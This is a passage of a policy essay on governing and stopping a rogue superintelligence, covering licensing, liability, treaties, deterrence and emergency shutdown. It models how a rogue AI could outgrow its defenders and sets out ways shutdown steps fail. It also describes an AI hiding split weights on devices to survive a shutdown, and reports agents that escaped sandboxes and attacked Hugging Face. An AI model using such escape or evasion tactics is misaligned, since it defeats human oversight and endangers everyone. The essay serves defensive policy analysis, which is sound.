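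The EU can lower its compute threshold as methods improve, and can designate a model that falls below it. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the regulator may only raise the thresholds. When doing so, officials are to consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", although more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. It would be easy to amend the bill to allow reductions, though a falling threshold would eventually cover ordinary firms too.

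Revenue thresholds leave a different gap, because FRONTIER counts a developer as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that sold nothing until it had built a superintelligence could spend $10 billion of its investors' money and avoid the audits. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced that superintelligence would be its first product. FRONTIER's incident reports and emergency orders would still apply to such a laboratory, but SB 53's fines would not. A test based on spending alone would be better.

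Legislators could instead define the threshold by what a model can do. The law would then cover a dangerous system that was cheap to train, but only if someone tested it, and a small group that trained one in secret would have no reason to submit it for testing.

### When a test comes too late

Requiring approval before release works best against a company that wants customers. It doesn't cover internal use, and all the leading laboratories use their strongest models internally. MONITOR, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, therefore has a serious gap. SAFE closes much of the gap by requiring tests before internal use, and the outside assessments in FRONTIER's July version also cover internal use.

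Even a test before internal use might come too late, because a superintelligence could escape during the test, as OpenAI's agents did. Approval before training would come early enough, but officials would have to judge a system that did not exist yet. They could more easily inspect the place where the company planned to train and test it. An inspector who saw that OpenAI's sandboxes could reach the internet through a software service could have required a fix without knowing anything about the model.

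Tests also need competent testers who are free to report bad results. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing one proposed framework, points out that a testing requirement binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors, since there are only about five leading laboratories. SAFE uses government testing, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on outside organizations.

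Under the July version of FRONTIER, the developer would choose and hire its own assessor, who might be lenient with a client worth millions. To counter this, the Commerce Department would license assessors and could revoke the licence of any whose clients' models turned out to be unsafe. But assessors would be immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The standard is also loose, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Someone who expected superintelligence to cure every disease could approve a system with a considerable chance of killing everyone.

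Requiring incident reports is less ambitious than requiring approval, but it might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. FRONTIER's July version counts loss of control as an incident even if nobody gets hurt, and the 72 hours for reporting it begin when a developer has good reason to believe it has occurred. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' unauthorized internet access in late May, so a report could have been due by early June, more than a month before the break-in. But the text doesn't define loss of control, and OpenAI might have argued that a few agents getting online did not qualify. A report would have alerted the government but would not itself have stopped the agents, and 72 hours is a long delay if the system is a superintelligence.

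Some fines are also small for the companies concerned. Breaking FRONTIER's reporting rules could cost up to $1 million a day, about 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing. The penalty rises to $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and wilful violations become crimes, according to Lori Trahan's office (2026). A 2025 Senate bill would require federal testing of models above 10^26 calculations, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

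### Damages, insurance and prison

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms. After the controversy over the bill, state lawmakers shifted their focus from liability to transparency, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). SAFE would bring liability back by making developers responsible for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

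The difficulty is that no company can pay for a global catastrophe. If a system has a yearly chance p of causing harm H, and its developer has assets A, the developer can expect to pay no more than

p × A, when A is less than H

If p is 1 in 10,000 and H is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the expected harm is $10 billion a year. But a company worth $500 billion can expect to pay only $50 million a year, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to spend more than that on prevention. If the catastrophe kills everyone, the company pays nothing, because nobody is left to sue it.

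The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a way around this in his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Courts would award punitive damages when a system caused a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If such near misses have a yearly chance q, the damages for each one would have to be

pH / q

With q at 10%, that comes to $100 billion, which the company in the example could pay. But if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the damages would be $1 trillion, twice what the company is worth. A court would also have to estimate p. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a judge would have had to decide how close the data theft came to causing a global disaster.

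Weil also recommends compulsory insurance. An insurer would want to inspect a laboratory before covering it, and a launch that no insurer would cover would be illegal. Developers would therefore pay for the risk before the launch, while courts still exist. But insurers cannot cover $100 trillion either. American nuclear power operators must have $500 million of insurance for each site and contribute to a shared fund after an accident. The total is about $16 billion, perhaps a tenth of what Japan expects the Fukushima accident to cost. Governments could require developers to buy as much cover as insurers can offer and still forbid launches whose worst case would far exceed it.

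None of this affects a small group with nothing to lose. A hobbyist with $10,000 can't pay damages and wouldn't buy the insurance, and a person who expects the world to end has no reason to fear a lawsuit or prison. Prison might deter an extortionist who hopes to enjoy the money, or an executive who expects the system to be safe enough that courts will still function after the launch.

Criminal law can also allow police to act before an attack. In the United States, for example, it is a crime to possess a dangerous germ without a peaceful purpose. The AI laws now in force have no equivalent for dangerous models. Such a law would be hard to write because a bank and a murderer could download the same model, and the murderer's purpose might not be clear until he typed in a goal.

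### The licensing of dangerous germs

The United States has licensed work with dangerous germs for decades. Its Federal Select Agent Program covers several dozen microbes and toxins, including anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories must register with the government, admit inspectors, and report thefts, losses and accidental releases. The FBI checks every person who will have access. The law excludes several groups, including people convicted of or under indictment for serious crimes, and users of illegal drugs. For the most dangerous agents, laboratories must also keep assessing whether each worker is suitable.

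The worst known failure came from an insider. In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists doubt the case against him. Rules on transferring these agents existed in 2001, but the FBI checks came afterwards. Those checks probably would not have excluded a respected scientist with no criminal record.

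Accidents are much more common. Registered laboratories report more than a hundred releases in a typical year, mostly possible exposures of their own staff. In 2015 the Defense Department found that one army site had sent live anthrax to 86 laboratories over about a dozen years, believing it was dead. In 2014 workers found vials of smallpox that had sat unregistered for decades in a government storeroom in Maryland.

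No one who passed the FBI checks is known to have used these agents for a mass attack. If about 10,000 people have had access at any given time since 2003, that is around 230,000 person-years without an attack. This record still can't rule out a yearly attack rate as high as 1 in 80,000 per person (at 95% confidence). If 1,000 people were able to launch a superintelligence, that rate would mean 0.0125 rogue launches a year, which is 125 times the limit for a 99% chance of surviving the century. So even a long-established licensing regime with no known attacks can't show that vetting is reliable enough. Requiring several people to approve each launch would help more than stricter background checks, because all of them would have to be dangerous or mistaken at once.

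Vetting organizations can fail. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, reported that it had set up a fake company and obtained a licence for radioactive material in 28 days. Its investigators then altered the licence so that they could order more than it allowed. Regulators tightened their checks, but when the office tried again with three fake companies for a 2016 report, one of them got a licence. The material could have gone into a dirty bomb, though not a nuclear one. A cult with a respectable front company might get an AI licence in a similar way.

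A licensing regime for germs or radioactive material is also easier to enforce because the physical material is hard to get, but that may not last. In 2018, Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, without a sample of the virus, using DNA they had ordered by post for about $100,000. A published AI model is even harder to license, because copying it takes no skill.

### Large firms and hidden projects

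One objection to licensing is that it protects the companies already on top. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023. A company that can afford hundreds of lawyers can handle the paperwork more easily than a new competitor can. FRONTIER's sponsors answer this objection with high thresholds that exempt firms spending under $1 billion in three years from the audits and the registration fee. This protects start-ups, but it also exempts the cheap systems that will matter most later.

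Large companies can also use their influence to weaken the rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for federal legislation, according to ARI. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. A regulator with its own testers would depend less on the companies it regulates, but it would have to compete with them for the same few experts.

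Licensing is partly meant to reduce the number of developers, since each additional capable actor adds to the risk. But having fewer developers also concentrates power, which Davidson and colleagues fear could help someone stage a coup. Licensing several independent laboratories and letting outsiders inspect them all would reduce that danger without giving everyone the model weights.

Another objection is that strict rules drive work abroad or underground. A treaty could deal with some of the developers who move abroad. Nobody can hide a gigawatt data centre, so a project that needs one cannot easily go underground. An illegal project would also struggle to attract investors and skilled staff. These replies work well while superintelligence is expensive, but once a system costs $100,000, a group could hide it in an ordinary office.

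Licensing could leave most of the danger untouched. Suppose 100 groups can launch a superintelligence. Ninety are careful, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of launching a rogue one in a given year, and ten are reckless, each with a 1 in 100 chance. The expected number of rogue launches is about 0.1 a year, and the careful groups account for less than 1% of it. If only the careful groups applied for licences, even perfect inspections would barely reduce that number. Officials would have to find the other ten groups, which would have strong reasons not to register.

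## Whether others could stop a rogue system after its launch

A reckless group that launches a superintelligence will probably not have the only one. Large developers tend to reach each new capability first, so several companies and governments should already have systems at least as good, along with far more chips, money and staff. A rogue AI would then face a larger number of equally capable opponents.

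The computer scientist Yann LeCun and others have suggested that well-meaning people could counter dangerous AI with more powerful defensive AI. *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* gives two conditions for this. People must be able to make the defensive AI reliably good, which nobody yet knows how to do, and it must keep a strong advantage over any rogue AI. Defenders can't assume that their own systems will behave as intended, since OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face.

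The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) gives a reason to hope that others could stop a rogue AI after its launch. The AI would probably have to steal computing power from scattered machines and overcome those machines' defences to get it, while defenders could devote whole data centres to hunting it.

Defenders usually have to obey the law. A company may not break into strangers' computers to delete a rogue AI's copies, and the police can do so only with legal authority, usually within their own country. The rogue AI can hack, bribe and steal in any country. Defenders also use most of their chips to serve customers, and the chips' owners would have to agree that the emergency was worth interrupting that business.

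### Obedient systems in more and more hands

In 2024 the AI safety researcher Seth Herd argued that people might die even if developers learned to make AI systems that do what their owners ask. He expected the first very capable systems to be obedient, partly because the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to everyone else's. He doubted that the first owner would use such a system to stop others from building one, so the number of owners would grow until one of them told their AI to hide, improve itself and take over.

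Better network security might not prevent this. Herd imagines that the system could build hidden automated factories, underground or even off Earth, to make more computers. It could keep improving itself until it had a weapon its rivals could not stop. He compares the owners to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others, although everyone would do better if nobody did. This version has more and more players, and they play only once, because whoever strikes first probably wins.

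One of Herd's readers thought he had contradicted himself. If a surprise attack can defeat every rival, the first owner, who has the fewest rivals, should have been able to stop the rest. If the first owner couldn't, a later one should find it harder still. The best answer is that the first owner might be able to attack but unwilling. A cautious government could refuse to start a bloody conflict that a later, more ruthless owner would not hesitate to start.

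Another reader pointed out that all the owners would have superhuman advisers, which could warn them that a war would ruin everyone and suggest a deal. This is a good reason to expect restraint from owners who want to live and prosper, but it gives no protection against an owner who wants everyone ruined.

Others mentioned nuclear deterrence, which has held so far among nine states. An aggressor might also face an alliance of everybody else. Herd accepted that a few governments could live with such a standoff for a while, though not indefinitely. Deterrence requires the victims to know who attacked them, and a system that has hidden for months might leave no trace of its owner.

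The most important objection is that attackers may not have such a large advantage. One reader thought that biotechnology came closest to what Herd described and that other fields were much less favourable to whoever struck first. If that is right, a hidden system would have to grow a great deal before it could win.

### How long it would take to catch up

Suppose a rogue AI starts with a share s of the defenders' resources. Its resources grow at a continuous rate r, and theirs at a rate d. After a time t its share is

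s × e^((r − d)t)

It draws level when the share reaches 1, which takes

t = ln(1/s) / (r − d)

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so suppose the defenders' resources double every nine months. A rogue AI that starts with a ten-thousandth of their resources would catch up in about 15 months if it doubled its own every month, and in about 20 years if it doubled them every six months. If its resources took nine months or more to double, it would never catch up.

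A ten-thousandth of the computing power of the Colossus 2 data centre alone is quite a lot, equivalent to 150 H100 chips. To match Colossus 2 after 15 months, the rogue AI would need the equivalent of 4.7 million H100s, because Colossus 2 would have grown too. It could hardly buy or steal that many without anyone noticing. But it might discover better methods that the defenders lacked, and if it got a hundred times as much out of each chip as they did, 47,000 would be enough. Still, monthly doubling is much more plausible in the first few months, when there are plenty of badly protected machines to steal, than in the last few.

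The rogue AI doesn't have to draw level if attacking is cheaper than defending. The offence-defence balance, k, is the amount a defender must spend to cancel each dollar that an attacker spends. The rogue AI can win once its share reaches 1/k, which takes

t = ln(1/(ks)) / (r − d)

| Defenders' cost of cancelling $1 of attack (k) | If the rogue AI doubles every month | If it doubles every six months |
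|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 18.7 months | 25 years |
| $1 | 14.9 months | 20 years |
| $10 | 11.2 months | 15 years |
| $100 | 7.5 months | 10 years |
| $1,000 | 3.7 months | 5 years |

At $10,000, the rogue system can win immediately. Otherwise, within the table's range, its growth rate matters more than the balance. Against a system that doubles monthly, making attacks a hundred times more expensive gives the defenders an extra seven and a half months, while slowing its doubling time to three months gives them almost four extra years.

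Early detection helps because a small rogue AI takes fewer resources to fight. If the AI's resources double every month, its share of the total is 0.4% after six months and 16% after a year. If defenders need 10 times the AI's resources to match it (k = 10), those who find it after six months need 4% of their own resources, while those who find it after a year need more than they have.

Destroying most of the rogue AI may only delay it. If defenders wipe out 99% of its resources and it starts doubling monthly again, it regains its former share in seven and a half months. Defenders would have to repeat the destruction indefinitely or keep the AI from growing faster than they do.

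A rogue AI that grows slowly might attack early, before its rivals get too far ahead. Such an attack could kill a great many people, but it would probably fail, and governments would then watch much more closely for the next one. The formula leaves out such warnings, as well as quarrels among the defenders, which would make things worse. It also assumes that only one rogue AI is growing at a time.

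### Hacking, germs and other ways to attack

Nobody has measured k for a superintelligence, and it probably differs a lot between types of attack. Computer security is the field where defenders have the most experience using AI. By Anthropic's count, the members of Project Glasswing used AI to find over 10,000 flaws in critical software.

Finding a flaw doesn't help defenders until someone fixes it and users install the fix. Attackers can study a published fix to work out what the flaw was, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox, so users who install it late become easier targets.

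In the long run, defenders might gain the advantage over attackers. They can search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and AI could write computer-checked proofs that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw. But if a program has 1,000 flaws and defenders fix 99% of them, an attacker needs only one of the remaining ten. Hospitals and water companies also use old equipment that is hard to update.

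RAND researchers have proposed protecting important systems with physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. For example, a hacker can't send a message through an unplugged cable. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends switches that let people shut down power stations by hand, and hardware that keeps autonomous machines from running without a cryptographic key. The mathematical limits are less certain than the physical ones, because most encryption relies on problems that people believe are hard but haven't proved to be.

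*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences against AI takeover, if they worked, would also stop an obedient superintelligence controlled by a criminal or a rogue state. Even open-weight models would then no longer threaten human extinction. Few other safeguards would protect people from both disobedient AI and bad owners.

Biology is probably more favourable to attackers. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Regulators first authorized a fully tested vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, almost eleven months later. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved very little. The G7 countries have since backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days after a new threat is identified.

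Even a vaccine that takes 100 days could come too late. If infections double every three days, 100 infections become 8 billion in 79 days. Real outbreaks slow as people stay at home and the virus runs out of people to infect. If masks and isolation lengthen the doubling time to ten days, 100 infections become about 100,000 in 100 days, and the vaccine arrives in time for nearly everyone. Masks also work when nobody knows which germ is spreading, which is important if an attacker releases several at once.

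If a rogue AI released germs that killed everyone before robots could replace human workers, it would lose its electricity and spare parts. Vermeer assumes that the most dangerous kind of rogue AI could keep itself running without people. No AI system can do that yet. This dependence on people protects humanity from a system that is trying to survive, but one pursuing a death cult's goal might release the germs anyway.

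Secure software and good vaccines wouldn't stop an AI from manipulating people. It could persuade or blackmail an engineer into giving it access, or convince officials that nothing was wrong. Requiring several people to approve important actions, and to confirm them face to face, would make this harder.

Defenders have a large advantage in an open fight because they have armies, while a newly launched AI has no missiles. But Herd worries that the AI could take control of somebody else's weapons, use drones to bomb the data centres of rival systems, or use fake messages to trick a government into firing its nuclear weapons. Data centres are much easier to destroy than to protect because they are huge and can't move.

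A rogue AI might attack by hacking, germs, persuasion and physical force, and might need only one of these to work. If defenders had an independent 90% chance of stopping each attack, they would have only a 66% chance of stopping all four.

### The time before a capability spreads

Defenders can prepare if they know what attackers will soon be able to do. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". Toner was replying to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose keeping the most dangerous AI away from malicious people by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models.

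Toner agrees that these measures can buy time but doesn't think they can work indefinitely. Governments can keep watching the most advanced systems, because those always need enormous data centres. But building a system with any particular ability, such as helping a novice to make smallpox, costs less every year. She asks readers to imagine that nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

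Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling who has AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though it had the advantage that bombs need enriched uranium.

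Toner suggests ways to use the buffer, though she warns that she is not an expert in security or biology. Governments could help power and water companies rebuild their computer security, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Developers could put the best models' hacking skills into widely used defensive software before attackers have similar models. To defend against germs, she suggests checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring outbreaks, and developing treatments that work on many viruses.

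In 2026 the buffer is already too short for some of these jobs. The Glasswing members had about five months before an open model caught up, while replacing the control systems in a country's power stations could take many years.

Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous capabilities before they appear. If the Glasswing members had known a year in advance what was coming, they would have had 17 months to prepare instead of five. At first they would have had no model to find the flaws, but they could have replaced old equipment and hired people to install fixes.

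Toner warns that if AI advances very quickly, the buffer may be too short to prevent a catastrophe. She also says her argument is about people misusing AI, and that she is much less optimistic about adapting to machines smarter than us. Defenders can guess how a terrorist would use a virus, because people have used germs as weapons before, but a superintelligence might attack in a way nobody had anticipated.

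The same preparations could still help a little against a rogue superintelligence. If better security makes machines harder to steal, the rogue AI grows more slowly. In the earlier example, a system that can double only every three months needs about five years to catch up, instead of 15 months. The first careful owners of a superintelligence could also use it during the buffer to look for unlisted attacks, if they could trust its answers.

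### Shutting it down in an emergency

Officials and companies have started to plan for an AI that has already escaped human control. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how AI companies are building layers of emergency shutdowns for their own systems.

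Amodei warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), some experts call this far-fetched because the internet has so many separate parts. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, objects to reports that AI companies are rehearsing for a disaster. He says people have been predicting catastrophic cyberattacks for thirty years, and that journalists treat the scenarios as evidence. He is right that a rehearsal doesn't make a disaster more likely, but it can reveal what officials would be unable to do.

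*Infinite Potential* (2025), by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, describes a crisis game that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the US president's national security advisers during a global cyberattack. They wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through the world's computers for no known reason. Many thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response to agents that had spread so far might be nearly impossible.

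A week's delay would hardly matter if the number of agents doubled monthly, but if it doubled daily, there would be 128 times as many by the end of the week. Officials also have no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025).

Once officials agree they must act, they need a way to switch the system off. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) sets out six steps for the United States, each more drastic than the one before.

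| Step | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or company using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud provider | It has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data centre | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or is unreachable |
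| Force networks to disconnect it | Internet companies | Officials miss a connection or lack clear legal powers |
| Cut off the electricity | Power company or government | Backup power keeps it running, or it uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. In two recent cases, data centres that lost their grid connection switched to backup power. Cutting the power would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on computers that officials can identify. If the AI can move to new computers faster than officials can find it and issue orders, it will probably escape. All six steps could also fail together, because a capable AI would try to make them fail, for instance by sending its owner false records.

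If the AI had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be much more destructive. Vermeer examines three that the United States might be able to attempt alone and at short notice.

One way to stop a rogue AI is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulses damage computers and power grids on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings might shield many of the computers inside them. The pulses could do more damage to the power grid than to computers, and people need the grid to stay alive and to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

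Another option is to shut down the internet. Engineers could attack the domain name system, the directory that converts the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations run its central servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, but a clever AI could store the numerical addresses and keep using the internet. Physically disconnecting the internet would be even harder, since it has over 1,500 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but this would also disrupt banks, hospitals and emergency services, and people would have to organize the hunt for the AI without the internet.

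Vermeer's third option is to release other AI programs to fight the rogue. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue's copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are still speculative. A hunter/killer under tight human control may be too slow to win, and giving it enough freedom to succeed could let it go rogue too. Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should make joint plans before a crisis because acting alone at short notice probably won't be enough.

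The worst shutdowns would themselves be catastrophes. Gruetzemacher expects that cutting off power and production on a large scale would disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Officials might hesitate until it was too late, or cause that suffering because of a false alarm. Food reserves and backup supplies of medicine and electricity would save lives and make leaders more willing to act in time.

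Even a successful shutdown might not get rid of the AI. Gruetzemacher describes how it could split its weights into pieces and hide them on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the program detected that governments were turning the networks back on, it would reassemble the AI, which could use what it had learned from its first attempt. To be nearly certain of preventing this, people would have to replace the world's computers and network equipment or leave the networks off for good. Gruetzemacher doubts they would do either unless the disaster had already come close to destroying humanity.

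## Preventing every launch: international bans, surveillance and action by whoever succeeds first

If people can't rely on stopping a rogue superintelligence after its launch, they have to prevent the launch. In the earlier worked example, that meant preventing 99.9% of launches. Chip controls, licences and better security at laboratories all leave gaps, so some researchers have proposed measures that would reach almost everywhere: a treaty banning the technology, threats to sabotage any country that rushes to build it, surveillance of the whole population, or decisive action by whoever builds a superintelligence first.

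### A treaty to halt development

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to build it safely, which might take decades. The two countries would form an Executive Council that could act only if both agreed, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

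Scher and colleagues think a narrower pause would achieve little. If only the United States stopped, they expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft limits training by the number of calculations it uses. Anyone could use up to 10^22 without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would have to submit their code and data beforehand, use only approved methods, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10^24 would be illegal, though the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10^23 calculations. These limits are strict. California's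 law on frontier models starts to apply at 10^26, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about 3 × 10^24 to train its V3 model.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Inspectors would then use cameras, power measurements and network data to check whether the chips were running old models or training new ones. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run one, so connecting them with slow cables would largely prevent training but still allow them to run models. If inspectors still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

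Scher and colleagues chose the chip limit to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24. A small business could therefore do minor training unobserved, but breaking the ban would be impractical.

The most controversial part is a ban on research into more capable AI. Scher and colleagues say they dislike it but see no alternative, because better methods would let people do more and more within the limits. A single invention can also undo the safety gained from years of caution. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of seven. To enforce the ban, officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. This seemed feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the necessary skills.

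Countries that refused to join the coalition could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one of them still tried to build a superintelligence, the coalition would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then take stronger action to disrupt the project. Taking stronger action against a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of war that arms control is supposed to prevent.

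The treaty would also have drawbacks even if everyone obeyed it. People would lose whatever benefits better AI could have brought to medicine and science, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could abuse their new powers to watch researchers and control computing. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse for freedom, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence with hardly any public oversight. They also admit that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

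### Whether inspectors could find a small secret project

Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. How much this matters depends on how quickly methods improve.

Suppose, as before, that the first superintelligence would take 10^28 calculations to train, and that a secret group is willing to run its chips for a year. The table shows how long it would take for better methods to bring the training within the group's reach. The 3-fold rate is close to several estimates of recent progress, and the 1.2-fold rate is a guess at how fast progress might continue under a research ban.

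| Hidden chips (H100s) | How hard they are to find | Years if methods improve 3-fold a year | Years if they improve 1.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 3 | 19 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 5 | 32 |
| 100 | Starting to become difficult | 7 | 44 |
| 16 | Legal without monitoring | 9 | 54 |

Without the research ban, the chip limits would work for only a few years before a group could train a superintelligence on a cluster that the treaty allowed. An effective ban could extend that to decades. The research ban therefore matters more than the inspections, although research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

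AI has made the treaty harder to enforce since Scher and colleagues drafted it. They wanted to halt progress before AI could automate AI research, because controlling what people do with finished models would take more invasive measures. OpenAI says it already has an automated research intern. A person could download a capable open model, run it at home on ten chips, which the treaty allows, and have it look for better AI methods. Officials would have no staff to interview, and no colleague could report the work. The open models of 2026 may not be good enough at research for this to succeed, but each year of delay gives such a person a better model to start from.

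The draft treaty is much stronger against large companies. A company can't hide a gigawatt data centre, and its lawyers wouldn't let it openly ignore a criminal ban. The treaty would remove most of the danger from careless laboratories for as long as training a superintelligence took thousands of chips. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card would be enough, only the research ban would offer any protection.

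Governments could cheat too. A state that wanted a secret laboratory could mislead inspectors about how many chips it has, and it would have more money than a cult and could hide the laboratory more easily. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to choose between trusting a treaty that someone may be breaking and abandoning it to build a superintelligence themselves.

### Threatening to sabotage rivals

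States that can't agree on a treaty might still hold each other back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

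Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Retaliation would be useless once a rogue superintelligence had escaped, so under MAIM a state must act before its rival finishes, when it has the least evidence about how close the rival is. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't show that someone inside has found a method that is ten times more efficient. A state therefore risks acting too late if it waits for proof, and bombing a project that was years from success if it doesn't.

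Past attacks on nuclear programmes have delayed them without ending them. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them fairly quickly. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put more money and people into a secret weapons programme. A state whose data centre had been bombed might likewise continue its AI work in secret, hidden from rivals and its own safety inspectors.

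MAIM also depends on good espionage, and spies who can watch a project closely can often copy its work. Each stolen set of weights would be another copy for some organization to guard, so states trying to restrain each other could increase the number of capable actors.

Threats of this kind don't work against an individual. To deter someone, a state must know whom to threaten and be able to take away something they value. Governments have cities and data centres at known addresses, but a programmer with a copy of the weights may be unknown until the launch, and a person who wants everyone to die has nothing to lose. Threats between states might still help indirectly, since a government that expects foreign missiles to hit any reckless project on its soil has a strong reason to inspect its own companies, though it can inspect only the projects it knows about.

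For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues combine deterrence with the non-proliferation measures that Toner criticized, such as tracking chips and guarding model weights. As she pointed out, those measures weaken as the cost of matching any particular system falls.

### Watching everybody

If almost anyone could launch a superintelligence, governments might try to watch almost everyone. Bostrom lists four ways to protect a civilization from an invention that would otherwise destroy it:

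- Restrict the development of technology.
- Change people's motives, so that the population no longer includes the full human range of them.
- Make preventive policing extremely effective.
- Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom expects only limited help from international bans and surveillance. Better policing would stop individuals and small groups, while global governance would stop states from racing or fighting. Policing also depends on global governance, because if even one country is left out, people there remain free to launch a superintelligence. According to Bostrom, general protection against inventions that let individuals cause mass destruction would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", and in some cases governments would need to have it running before anyone made the invention.

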